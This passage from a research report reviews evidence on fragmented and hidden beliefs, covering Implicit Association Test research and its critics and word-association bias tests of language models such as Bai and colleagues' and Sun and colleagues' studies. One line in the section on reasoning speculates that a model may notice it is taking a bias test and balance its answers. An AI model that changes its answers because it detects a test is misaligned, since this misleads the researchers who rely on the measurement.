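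The context also differed. Smolin and Wilder reworded the decision but never suggested an answer, while Xu and colleagues gave the model a plausible wrong answer or a lot of information about it. A model that is coherent across neutral prompts can still be swayed by misleading ones, just as a person may give sixteen consistent opinions about a patient and abandon all of them when a senior colleague disagrees.

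Capability probably matters too, since the models that Smolin and Wilder found most coherent were stronger than the open ones that Xu and colleagues tested. But size alone may not be enough. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay the same as its context grows. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics did help.

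An experiment could combine the two designs by adding a colleague's mistaken opinion about the patient to all sixteen prompts. If one estimate controls the answers, a single change in *z* should predict how much each answer shifts. If the stated probability shifted but the decisions did not, the model would be agreeing with the colleague in words only.

### What a fragmentationist can reply

A defender of fragmented belief can accept all of Smolin and Wilder's results, because fragments are supposed to be internally coherent. That coherence is why Lewis got around Princeton so well. If he had answered sixteen questions about directions while on Nassau Street, a single number for where he thought north was would have fitted all his answers. A single but different number would have fitted the answers he gave on the train. Finding the split would have required comparing the two sets of answers.

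Smolin and Wilder did not make that kind of comparison. They fitted the hidden number separately to each case, and all sixteen prompts about a case used the same language and description. Their test with two numbers could have found a split between reports and decisions, but not one between English and Arabic or between medicine and Werewolf. The test across domains does not rule out such splits either, because a person with badly divided beliefs could still apply the same betting rule in every domain.

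The reply runs into a danger that Egan admits: fragments can fit any behaviour if their boundaries can be moved. A fragmentationist should therefore say in advance where the boundary lies. Researchers could then describe the same patients in two languages, or ask about the same fact in the style of an encyclopedia and of a casual chat, and see whether two hidden numbers now predict the answers better than one. Psychologists face a similar choice when they ask whether one factor or two explain people's scores on different tests of the same attitude.

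## Do implicit attitude tests reveal a second set of attitudes in people?

The best-known indirect test of attitudes is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues introduced in 1998. An attitude is a liking or dislike, such as a preference for White people over Black people. With an explicit measure, researchers ask people about their attitudes directly. With the IAT, they infer attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures. Many people who report no racial preference seem to show one on the IAT. If they have one attitude that they report and another that guides their quick reactions, this would be a very common example of a divided mind.

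### Seven blocks and one score

In the race IAT, faces and words appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant sorts each as quickly as possible by pressing a left or right key. The good words include "joyful" and "friendship", and the bad words include "poison" and "nasty". The table combines the procedure from *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) with the trial counts from *The individual-level precision of implicit measures* (Cummins and Hussey, 2026).

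| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Black faces | White faces |
| 2 | 20 | Good words | Bad words |
| 3 | 20 | Black faces and good words | White faces and bad words |
| 4 | 40 | As in block 3 | As in block 3 |
| 5 | 20 | White faces | Black faces |
| 6 | 20 | White faces and good words | Black faces and bad words |
| 7 | 40 | As in block 6 | As in block 6 |

Some participants get the two pairings in the opposite order. Only the 120 trials in blocks 3, 4, 6 and 7 count towards the score.

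If someone sorts faster when White faces share a key with good words, researchers infer a preference for White people. To calculate the score, called *D*, they subtract the average time for that pairing from the average time for the other pairing, then divide by the standard deviation of all the times from both. Eight invented trials illustrate the calculation.

| Pairing | Times in milliseconds | Average |
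|---|---|---|
| White faces with good words | 500, 600, 700, 1,000 | 700 |
| Black faces with good words | 600, 700, 800, 1,100 | 800 |

The standard deviation of all eight times is about 207 milliseconds, so *D* is 100/207, or 0.48. Dividing by the standard deviation stops people with slow, erratic responses from getting high scores just because their times vary a lot. Project Implicit, the nonprofit that offers the test online, used to describe scores from 0.15 as a weak preference, from 0.35 as moderate and from 0.65 as strong. It would have told this person that they had a moderate preference for White people.

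### Reasons to suspect a second attitude

Morehouse and Banaji (2024), in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, trace the research to a mismatch between what people said and how society looked. By the 1980s, White Americans expressed much less racial hostility in surveys than they once had, but racial inequality in housing, jobs and health care persisted. People might have had attitudes that the surveys missed, and the Implicit Association Test (IAT) seemed to detect them. According to the University of Washington, about 70% of people who took the race test in its first decade showed a preference for White people, while surveys generally put the figure below 20%.

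These percentages are weak evidence of two attitudes, because both depend on where researchers draw the line between a preference and none. The correlation between self-report and IAT scores is more informative. People who report stronger preferences tend to get higher IAT scores, but only to a limited extent. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, gives correlations of 0.31 for race, 0.63 for politics and 0.13 for self-esteem.

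A weak correlation doesn't require two attitudes either. If both measures reflect the same attitude and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with that attitude. For example, if self-report correlates with the attitude at 0.8 and the IAT at 0.4, the two measures will correlate at 0.32, almost exactly the figure for race.

Another argument for a second attitude is that implicit biases tend to return after experimenters have reduced them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain this as they explain renewal, by a fragment that never changed. Lai and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing implicit racial preferences*, also cite research suggesting that implicit preferences change through different mechanisms from explicit ones. But an exercise just before the test may only change what is on a person's mind for a while. Someone who has just read about a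 heroic Black firefighter may find it easier to pair Black faces with good words, and the effect will wear off as the story fades. The old score would then return even if the person had only one attitude.

### What do the reaction times measure?

On the traditional account, the IAT measures associations, which are links between ideas that make one bring the other to mind, as "salt" does with "pepper". An association doesn't represent anything as true. Someone who thinks of pepper on hearing "salt" hasn't formed an opinion about either. If the IAT measures only associations, a high score doesn't reveal a second *belief*, as this report uses the word. *Direct self-reports outperform implicit bias tests in predicting race-related behavior* (Dolan, 2026) describes a related suspicion among sceptics, that the test picks up general knowledge of the culture. For example, people can know that films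 often cast Black men as criminals without thinking that Black men are criminals.

Many psychologists now think that the scores depend on propositions, which can be true or false. Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva cite growing evidence for this view, for both indirect and explicit measures, in *How Should We Think About Implicit Measures and Their Empirical "Anomalies"?*. For example, counterexamples to a stereotype can shift people's implicit racial evaluations, but the effect depends strongly on whether people notice the pattern in what they see. A mere association should require less understanding. If this view is right, the IAT may measure beliefs, but they could be the same beliefs that people report in a questionnaire.

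Some of a person's score on the Implicit Association Test, known as *D*, may reflect how cautiously they respond rather than their attitudes. *Challenging the Mechanism for the Implicit Association Test*, by LaFollette, Rubez and colleagues, analysed the speed and accuracy of 115,601 people on 39 topics. It used a statistical model to separate how easily people reached a decision from how certain they needed to be before pressing a key. The need for certainty, called response caution, explained more of the variation in *D* than ease of decision did. Chicago Booth Review's *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?* explains that people tend to become more cautious on the pairing that goes against the stereotype, which raises their scores.

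LaFollette and colleagues do not think this invalidates the IAT. Caution was also the best predictor of the biases people reported, so it can't be pure noise. Perhaps some people know they have a bias and slow down to avoid mistakes. But then *D* would partly measure how people manage an attitude they know about, which would make it a poor guide to a separate attitude.

Researchers also disagree about whether people are aware of what the IAT measures. Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, write of attitudes "of which the actor may lack awareness". An indirect test can work without the participant's awareness, but Gawronski (2019) explains that this doesn't show participants are unaware. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht reports in *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle* that people can predict their implicit scores with surprising accuracy.

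This counts against the idea of an unconscious attitude, but fragments of belief don't have to be unconscious. Lewis, for example, could have said which way Nassau Street ran and which way the railway ran. People might likewise know both that they have a quick reaction to Black faces and that they reject it.

### High consistency, low stability

According to Gawronski and colleagues, the IAT's internal consistency (how well different parts of one test agree with each other) is about as good as psychologists expect of a questionnaire, but its stability (how well people keep their relative positions when they take the test again) is only moderate to low.

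Schimmack reports on more than 3,000 medical students who took the race IAT three times over six years. Their scores correlated at 0.37 to 0.40 between occasions. Their ratings of how warmly they felt towards each group correlated at 0.43 to 0.52.

Low stability and high consistency can occur together if scores vary systematically from day to day. Suppose the two halves of a test correlate at 0.8 on the same day, and scores from different days correlate at 0.4. Then about 40% of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between people, another 40% reflects differences specific to that day, and the remaining 20% is random. Many theories assume that the test mainly measures associations that persist in memory (Elder, Wilson and Calanchini, 2024). These theories have trouble explaining the day-specific variation.

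Gawronski and colleagues expect scores on implicit tests to be unstable, because they think the test measures whatever information is active at that moment. They cite a study in which scores were considerably more stable when the test itself included a relevant background. Recall depends on cues in a similar way, and a single memory store is enough to explain this pattern.

The medical students' results suggest that the part of their IAT scores that changed between occasions has little to do with the attitudes people report. Their IAT scores correlated at 0.19 to 0.20 with the ratings they gave on the same occasion, and at 0.17 to 0.19 with ratings from other years. If both measures had tracked the same changing attitude, the same-occasion correlations should have been clearly higher. The changes in IAT scores could reflect a quick reaction that ratings miss, or just how alert and cautious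 the students were each time.

Either way, a single test is a poor guide to an individual. Cummins and Hussey give a standard formula for the error in one score:

standard error = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − stability)

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 and a stability of 0.4, the standard error is 0.31. The 95% confidence interval for the invented participant's score of 0.48 then runs from −0.13 to 1.09, so this person might strongly prefer White people or have no preference.

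### Can the IAT predict what people do?

If people have a second attitude that guides action, measuring it should help predict their behaviour. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009) combined 122 research reports with 14,900 participants. The IAT correlated at 0.274 on average with behaviour, judgements and physiological responses, while self-report correlated at 0.361. But in 32 samples on behaviour between Black and White people, the IAT predicted behaviour significantly better than self-report did, perhaps because people disguise their racial attitudes when asked.

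*Predicting ethnic and racial discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) is much less favourable to the IAT, finding that it predicted discrimination no better than simple explicit measures did. Schimmack discusses a more recent meta-analysis, which suggests that even a perfectly reliable IAT would explain only about 2% of the variation in behaviour beyond what self-report explains. He thinks even this may be too high, because the researchers did not correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They also included a correlation of 0.58 with brain activity from a study of twelve people.

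The IAT can also improve predictions of behaviour slightly even if people have only one attitude, as Axt, Buttrick and Feng explain. Suppose again that this single attitude correlates 0.8 with self-report and 0.4 with the IAT, and that it correlates 0.5 with some behaviour. Self-report alone will explain 16% of the variation in the behaviour. Adding the IAT raises this to 16.6%, because a second imperfect measure helps to correct the error in the first. In a study of several thousand people, this gain would probably be statistically significant.

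Researchers can avoid this mistake with a structural equation model, which estimates the hidden factors behind the scores, like the number Smolin and Wilder inferred from a language model's answers, and allows for random error in each measure. Axt, Buttrick and Feng describe an earlier analysis of 250 outcomes in which such models reached the same conclusion as ordinary regression 91% of the time, so random error probably doesn't explain most of the IAT's extra predictive power. However, unless the researcher also allows for errors that similar tests share, the model doesn't correct for them.

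Gawronski and colleagues think that averaging over all kinds of behaviour hides an important pattern. They expect indirect measures to best predict spontaneous behaviour, such as how far away someone sits, and explicit measures to best predict deliberate behaviour, such as a vote. Studies designed to compare the two often find this pattern, but comparisons between studies mostly don't, possibly because researchers often measure spontaneous behaviour only once, which makes the measurement unreliable.

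### One factor or two?

Schimmack argues that the IAT and self-report mostly measure the same factor, each with a lot of error. If people had a separate implicit attitude, indirect measures should correlate more strongly with each other than with self-report. In the data he examined, the race IAT correlated at 0.31 with self-report but only 0.24 with evaluative priming, another indirect measure, in which people classify good and bad words just after seeing a Black or White face.

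Low agreement between indirect measures is common. Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025), in *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures*, note it among the IAT and two tasks that test whether people associate Black men with weapons. But these tasks differ in their instructions and time limits, so two of them could measure the same attitude and still agree poorly. Axt, Buttrick and Feng cite contrary evidence from an analysis of more than 20,000 people, in which six of seven indirect measures fitted a shared implicit factor better than an explicit one.

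The psychologists Michelangelo Vianello and Yoav Bar-Anan replied to Schimmack with a different model of the same data. In their model, a stronger implicit preference predicted less contact between races (a standardised effect of −0.12) after controlling for explicit attitudes, which had an effect of −0.24. In Schimmack's model, the explicit effect was −0.49 and the implicit effect (0.09) was not distinguishable from zero.

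The two models treat similarities between tests differently. According to *Reply to Vianello, Bar-Anan, Kurdi, Ratliff, and Cunningham* (2020), a post on Schimmack's blog Replication Index, Vianello and Bar-Anan assume that a single method factor affects all the indirect measures, whatever their topic. Schimmack instead allows for errors shared by similar tests of prejudice, such as the standard race IAT and a shorter version. He says his model is simpler and fits better. That is a good reason to prefer it, but the size of the disagreement shows how much the results depend on an assumption about error.

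Benedek Kurdi, Kate Ratliff and William Cunningham gave a very different reply. By Schimmack's account, they accept his statistical results but think the IAT is still useful because attitudes arise from the interaction of a person and a situation. Schimmack objects that researchers have long promoted the test as a way to measure something that self-report can't. If the test mostly measures what self-report does, a questionnaire would be a less expensive way to measure it.

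### Machery and his critics

The philosopher Edouard Machery concluded in 2021 that indirect measures have little value. He argued that there is no evidence that indirect and explicit measures reflect two distinct attitudes, that whatever indirect measures reflect isn't unconscious, and that their scores are unstable and predict behaviour badly. Gawronski and colleagues wrote their paper as a reply, but they agree with him that there is no evidence of two distinct attitudes. On the theories they favour, both kinds of response draw on the same stored information, and the IAT records what that information leads people to do quickly and without much thought.

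Machery also cited a meta-analysis of experiments that changed people's scores on indirect measures without corresponding changes in their behaviour. Gawronski and colleagues replied that an IAT score is itself behaviour with several causes. An experiment might, for instance, lower people's scores by making them less cautious, without affecting how they treat anyone.

This is a reasonable defence of the test, but it doesn't support the claim that people have a second attitude. If a separate attitude guides people's quick reactions, changing it should change those reactions. Researchers have not found such changes, which suggests either that the experiments never changed the attitude or that it has little influence.

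### An experiment designed by people who disagree

*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers who disagree design together and publish jointly. The study had 2,114 White American participants. Its thirteen authors included Eric Uhlmann, who had worked on the favourable 2009 meta-analysis, and Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who had worked on the critical 2013 one.

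Participants took four indirect tests: the standard race IAT, a version with only Black faces, evaluative priming, and the affect misattribution procedure, in which people judge an unfamiliar image after briefly seeing a face. They also reported their racial attitudes and completed four laboratory tasks that measured discrimination, for example by asking whether they would trust a partner with money. Axt and colleagues used structural equation models and repeated the analysis many times, making different reasonable choices each time, so that no single choice would determine the result.

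Self-report explained about 45% of the variation in discrimination, and indirect measures explained about another 2.5%. These percentages refer to a general tendency to discriminate, which the researchers inferred from four tasks that were not very reliable individually. The raw correlations were much smaller. Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025) gives the race IAT's correlations with the four tasks as 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11.

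Some evidence suggested that indirect measures predicted behaviour better among people with less self-control or less motivation to control their prejudice. This fits the idea that quick reactions affect behaviour mainly when nothing restrains them. It doesn't show that those reactions are stored separately from the attitudes people report, because people can also restrain the effects of reported attitudes.

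Axt and colleagues accept that their results can be read optimistically or pessimistically. Optimists can point out that the indirect measures predicted something that self-report missed, even after correction for random error, and that a small effect might matter if it influences many decisions. Pessimists can reply that a few direct questions predicted far more than four specialised tests did, and that a laboratory game with money differs from a job interview. All the collaborators want to test next whether the results apply in organisations where people are accountable for their decisions.

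Schimmack, who was not one of the collaborators, objects to their statistical model in Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*. The model has separate implicit and explicit factors, which correlate at only 0.41. But the implicit factor reflects almost only the two IATs, since it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in evaluative priming and about 6% in affect misattribution. The model also assumes that the two IATs share no errors, although they are nearly the same task. In *Willful Incompetence*, he compares the two IATs to two thermometers in direct sunlight, which agree with each other better than with one in the shade because they share the same error.

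He fitted a model with one factor, and the fit was not quite adequate, scoring 0.914 on an index where 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.994 when he allowed for shared errors between the two IATs, between the two self-report measures and between two of the behavioural tasks. One attitude can therefore account for the data, but the high score is weaker evidence for this because he chose which shared errors to allow after seeing where the simpler model failed.

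In another version, Schimmack kept two factors but assumed that the IAT and affect misattribution were equally valid, since they predicted behaviour about equally well. The correlation between the factors then rose to 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.92). Schimmack's criticism makes the gap between implicit and explicit attitudes look much smaller, but the two may still differ, because the interval excludes 1.

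### Two attitudes or two ways of measuring one?

Even if psychologists agreed on the number of factors, they would not know how many attitudes a person has stored, because factors describe differences between people. Two separate attitudes could produce a single factor if the same upbringing shaped both, so that people who held one strongly also held the other strongly. A single attitude could also produce two factors if some people edit their questionnaire answers more than others do, or press the keys more cautiously on the implicit test.

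To test whether the two attitudes are stored separately, a study would have to try to change each one without changing the other. If one intervention changed people's quick reactions to Black colleagues but not their considered opinions, and another did the reverse, that would be a double dissociation. It would not prove separate storage, but it would be much stronger evidence than a correlation of 0.41. Axt and colleagues measured attitudes without trying to change them, so their study could not show a double dissociation.

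For now, the evidence fits one attitude measured by two imperfect methods better than it fits two stored attitudes. Measurement error can explain most of the weakness of the tests' correlation with self-report, and changes in what is on people's minds can explain why biases return. The 2.5% may reflect something people don't report, but it could also be the same attitude before they have had time to reconsider it. Researchers have adapted the IAT for language models, but models have no reaction times of this kind, so a gap between a model's statements about a group and the words it associates with that group needs a separate explanation.

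## Do word association tests reveal hidden attitudes in language models?

The IAT relies on reaction times, so researchers have to measure something else in language models. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured which words a model puts together. They compared the models with people who support equality but still show a bias on the IAT. If that comparison holds, a model may have attitudes that it doesn't state in its polite answers to direct questions.

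### Sixteen words and two labels

Their prompt lists some words in random order and tells the model to write one of two labels after each. The labels might be "Julia" and "Ben", with words about home and work, or "black" and "white", with pleasant and unpleasant words. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words, such as "wonderful" and "joyful", and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, such as "horrible" and "painful". For this test, the score is:

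bias = N(black, unpleasant) / N(black) + N(white, pleasant) / N(white) − 1

Here N(black, unpleasant) is the number of unpleasant words that the model labelled "black", and N(black) is the number of all words with that label. GPT-4's answer scores 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1, the highest possible score. If each label had received four words of each kind, the score would be 4/8 + 4/8 − 1 = 0. A perfect reversal of the stereotype scores −1. In another example, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. The score for that answer is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

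Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, using over 33,000 prompts. The average score in the main run was 0.24. GPT-4 averaged 0.39, and a small Llama 2 model averaged 0.03.

GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on an explicit measure, the Bias Benchmark for QA. Some of the benchmark's questions leave out the information needed to answer them, such as one about which of two unemployed people didn't work hard enough. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" on 98% of these questions.

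These tests took place between December 2023 and May 2024 on models that developers have since replaced. Some newer models still make stereotyped associations. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to match Dutch street slang and standard Dutch words with names such as Mohamed and Thomas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, but Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. These results also predate the newest models by about a year.

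### People given the same task

Oldenhof and colleagues also gave the word-matching task to forty Dutch speakers, whose average score of 0.84 was between those of GPT-5.1 and Claude. In 100 of the 160 tests they completed, the speakers matched every slang word with the name that suggested a migration background and every standard word with the other name.

These people were under no time pressure and could see what they were writing. Oldenhof and colleagues think that many noticed the two kinds of words and sorted the whole list by one rule. They conclude that the task indirectly measures explicit attitudes and doesn't capture the automatic reactions the IAT is meant to measure.

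The participants in the main study also expressed the association openly. When 83 people rated the two varieties of Dutch on a 100-point scale, they placed the slang 45 points closer to "with a migration background" than standard Dutch. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 put the difference at about 50 points. On this topic, the models' direct and indirect answers agree.

The association may also come from knowing where the slang originated. It developed among young people in Dutch cities where many migrants from Turkey, Morocco, Suriname and the Antilles had settled. Someone who knows this may match "doekoe", a slang word for money, with the name Mohamed without thinking any less of people with that name.

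In the blog post *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a researcher who signs as Jessica makes a similar point about an early version of Bai and colleagues' study. A model trained on an enormous amount of text will learn countless links between groups and activities, and some are worth keeping. For example, it should probably associate yoga more with women than with men, and it has to learn a stereotype to recognise one.

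This objection is stronger for yoga than for "horrible", because no fact about the world makes "horrible" a better match for black people than for white people. But a model can have learned that a racist would pair the words this way, and the prompt doesn't specify whose view to give.

### A choice with no way out

The benchmark lets a model answer that it can't tell, whereas the association prompt requires a label for every word and allows no other text. GPT-4's two results may therefore differ partly because only one test allowed it to decline. A fairer comparison would add "neither" to the labels, or remove "not enough info" from the benchmark.

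A model that has to sort sixteen words will probably follow a pattern, and pleasant versus unpleasant is the obvious one. If the first few pairs it writes establish a rule, the remaining pairs may follow that rule. In that case, sixteen matching answers are much weaker evidence than sixteen independent ones.

In one version of the test, Claude 3 Opus had to divide pleasant and unpleasant words between a surname typical of African Americans and one typical of White Americans. Its average score over fifty runs was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.44 to 0.11. Scores range from −1 to 1, so an interval this wide means that nearly every run scored close to one of those limits. The model seems to have separated the pleasant words from the unpleasant ones almost perfectly in nearly every run, but it kept changing which surname got the pleasant ones.

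Fifty extreme answers in opposite directions can therefore average out to near zero, and an extreme answer in a single run is weak evidence of an attitude unless the direction is stable. GPT-4's direction was stable for the labels "black" and "white", where it scored almost exactly 1 on average, but not for Arab and European names. With one wording of the instructions it averaged −1, which means that the Arab name always received the pleasant words, but with two others it averaged 0.21 and 0.12.

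Abramski, Rossetti and Stella avoid the forced choice in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) by using free associations, in which a person or a model responds to a cue word with any words they associate with it. They build a network from the responses and estimate how strongly one word activates another. People and models can do this task in the same way, which makes their results easier to compare. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing their own scores directly with IAT scores.

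### When "black" is a colour

The word "black" can mean a color or a race, an ambiguity that a photograph of a face doesn't have. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), including Bai, argue in *Aligned but Blind* that this ambiguity explains much of the racial bias in these tests. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, using 9,232 prompts with direct and indirect questions matched for length, wording and content.

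Post-training reduced the share of biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% when the model was asked directly whether, say, black goes with "revolver" and white with "wallet". But when the model had to pair the words itself, the share rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

But when the labels were names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model made the biased pairing 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. When the prompt stated that "black" and "white" were colours, the model made the biased pairing 93.6% of the time, almost the same rate as with no explanation. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model was reading the two words as colours.

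GPT-4's answers in the earlier study sometimes look like this too. In one example, it labelled a revolver, a rifle and a grenade "black", which seems to fit a racist stereotype. But it also labelled a wallet "black" and ice cream "white".

Sun and colleagues tested their explanation on a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. They copied its internal activity at "black" and "white" in the association prompts and inserted it into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They then measured how far this moved the answer towards "colour" and away from "race". After post-training, activity from the ordinary association prompts moved the answer towards "colour" by 0.188, and activity from prompts that mentioned colour did so by 0.189. Activity from racial names moved it towards "race" by 0.345.

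Sun and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches a model to suppress stereotypes when it represents race, and that the model does not suppress them when it represents only a colour. To test this further, they replaced the model's activity at "black" and "white" with activity from a prompt that was clearly about race. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model on 431 examples in which the words referred to race reduced them to 42.4%.

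These interventions are good evidence that reading "black" as a race reduces the bias. The evidence that post-training *caused* the blindness is weaker. Before post-training, the inserted activity hardly changed the answer in either direction, which Sun and colleagues take to mean that the model represented race and colour about equally. But activity from names like DeShawn hardly changed it either, so the method may work badly on that version of the model. The smaller model also gave biased answers to 61.1% of the direct questions after post-training, so it lacked the split between unbiased direct answers and biased associations that the mechanism is supposed to explain.

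If the mechanism is right, the comparison with people looks much weaker. Someone who takes the race IAT sees faces and knows that the test is about race. A model that treats "black" as a colour and links it with "tragic" may be drawing on the association between black clothes and funerals. It would have one set of associations, and the wording would determine which of them it used, just as "lake" made Tulving and Thomson's participants think of the wrong kind of water. The output could still hurt a reader, so Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial.

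The ambiguity of labels that are also colour names can't explain every result. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found that models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender", regardless of language. GPT-4 also scored 0.76 when it divided words about work and family between men's and women's names.

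### Reasoning before the answer

The IAT hurries people so that they can't think about their answers, whereas many current models reason at length before answering. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the word association test with and without reasoning, using the fifteen stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found a consistent bias.

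| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the clearest, because Apsel and Jones could switch reasoning on and off in a single model. For OpenAI, they had to compare two models, which may differ in ways besides reasoning.

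Apsel and Jones tested whether Claude behaves, as it first seems to, like a person whose considered opinion overrides a quick reaction. They used words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral in themselves, but people mostly write about causing bad things and restoring good ones. When asked directly, the models did not rate such groups of words as significantly different in pleasantness, but they tended to pair "restore" with pleasant words and "cause" with unpleasant ones. Reasoning did not significantly change this in any model.

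Apsel and Jones infer that reasoning doesn't weaken learned associations in general. It may instead draw on values about social groups that the model learned in post-training. Developers may have taught these values in different ways, which would explain why Gemini and Llama barely changed. This weakens the comparison with people if deliberation is supposed to move all of a person's answers towards their stated views.

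However, a thoughtful person might also pair "restore" with "happiness". The task requires a choice, this pairing makes sense, and nobody has taught them that it is wrong. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning is selective, but it doesn't show that reasoning works differently in models and people.

The differences between topics fit Sun and colleagues' explanation fairly well. Reasoning reduced the score most when the model had to link "black" and "white" with guilt and innocence. It made almost no difference to the score for "dark" and "light", which have many meanings unrelated to skin. Perhaps a model that reasons is more likely to notice that a question concerns race, and then balances its answers. It might also notice that it is taking a bias test. Apsel and Jones did not analyse the chains of thought, which could show whether either happened. They accept that a model with a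 lower score may still be biased in other ways.

The number of tokens a model writes while reasoning can serve as a rough substitute for reaction time. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) counted these tokens for pairings that fitted or contradicted common associations. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 wrote more tokens for pairings that contradicted the associations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a reversed or inconsistent pattern, which Lee and Lai attribute to safety training that flagged sensitive pairings.

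Token counts seem to reflect difficulty much as human effort does. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that people took longer on the content moderation decisions for which models wrote more, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) examined the same relationship in puzzles that require finding the best explanation. But a long chain of thought is closer to deliberation than to a quick reaction. If a model writes more because a word pairing looks offensive, the extra length resembles the response caution that also raises people's IAT scores.

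### Do the scores predict decisions?

A model's associations would matter more, and look more like beliefs, if they guided its decisions. Bai and colleagues therefore designed a second test, the LLM Relative Decision Test. In one version, the model writes short profiles of a Black and a White preschooler who are entering a drawing competition, then suggests which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". The score is the share of decisions that go against the disadvantaged group, so an unbiased model would score 50%. In three variations, all models together averaged 62–64%.

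This test names the children's race, so the model can't mistake it for a colour. When Bai and colleagues replaced the original words with synonyms, GPT-4 still gave the unpleasant word to the Black child 70% of the time. But the test still forces the model to give one child the unpleasant word. When they asked GPT-4 about one person at a time, it approved of Julia leading a workshop on careers 94% of the time and Ben 100% of the time.

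Bai and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4's associations predicted its decisions. They fitted a logistic regression to 617 pairs of answers and found that a one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68. According to the regression, GPT-4 made the biased decision 61% of the time when the association score was 0, meaning its associations were balanced, and 81% of the time when the score was 1. The link is modest, as including the association score improved a standard measure of fit by about 10%.

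The design probably exaggerates the link. GPT-4 completed both tasks in a single prompt, so its own word pairs were in its context when it made the decision. A model that has just written "wedding – Julia" may assign Julia to the wedding workshop for consistency. The two tasks also used closely matched words, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the decisions less realistic.

They put both tasks in one prompt to account for "individual" differences, as a psychologist would by giving both tasks to the same person. But GPT-4's runs differ because of the stereotype being tested, the wording or the random sampling, not because of lasting differences in attitude.

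Some results from separate prompts suggest that a model can score low on the association test and still make biased decisions. GPT-4's average score for African American surnames in the main run was almost exactly zero, but in one version of the hiring test it recommended the Black applicant for the lower-status job 80% of the time. The small Llama 2 model had the lowest association score. It was among the less biased models in the main decision test, but it made more biased decisions than GPT-4 did in two variations of that test.

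A fair test would start with a task people actually give to models, and Jessica suggests summarising and ranking job applications, then comparing the results with how people do the same work. Researchers could send a model identical applications under different names, in separate conversations, with reasoning switched on if employers would use it that way. In other conversations, they would measure the model's associations with the groups those names suggest, using several wordings and allowing the answer "neither", and ask directly for its views on those groups.

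To reveal a hidden attitude, association scores would have to predict better than the model's direct answers which applicants it ranks lower. They should also do so for new stereotypes and new models. To separate an attitude from knowledge of a stereotype, researchers could ask the model which pairings a prejudiced person would choose. If its own pairings matched that list but the applicants' names didn't affect its rankings, the test would have measured the model's knowledge of the stereotype. If the rankings followed the pairings even though its direct answers rejected the stereotype, that would be much better evidence of a hidden attitude than the way it sorted sixteen words.

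## Do misconceptions survive alongside the correct theory?

Psychologists use implicit attitude tests to look for views that people don't report. They have also used reaction times to look for ideas that people have given up. Young children tend to think that the sun goes round the Earth, that plants aren't alive and that air is nothing. They learn otherwise at school, and researchers long assumed that the scientific theory then replaced the childish one. If the childish theory stays in memory instead, nearly every educated adult has two incompatible accounts of the same things, and muddles like Lewis's about Princeton are very common.

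### Two hundred statements at speed

Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested this in *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012). As Scientific American describes the experiment, 150 college students judged 200 statements true or false while a computer timed them. The statements covered ten domains: astronomy, evolution, fractions, genetics, germs, matter, mechanics, physiology, thermodynamics and waves. Each domain had five concepts, and each concept had four matched statements. One set from astronomy looks like this:

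| Statement | Childhood intuition | Science |
|---|---|---|
| The moon revolves around the Earth. | True | True |
| The sun revolves around the moon. | False | False |
| The sun revolves around the Earth. | True | False |
| The Earth revolves around the sun. | False | True |

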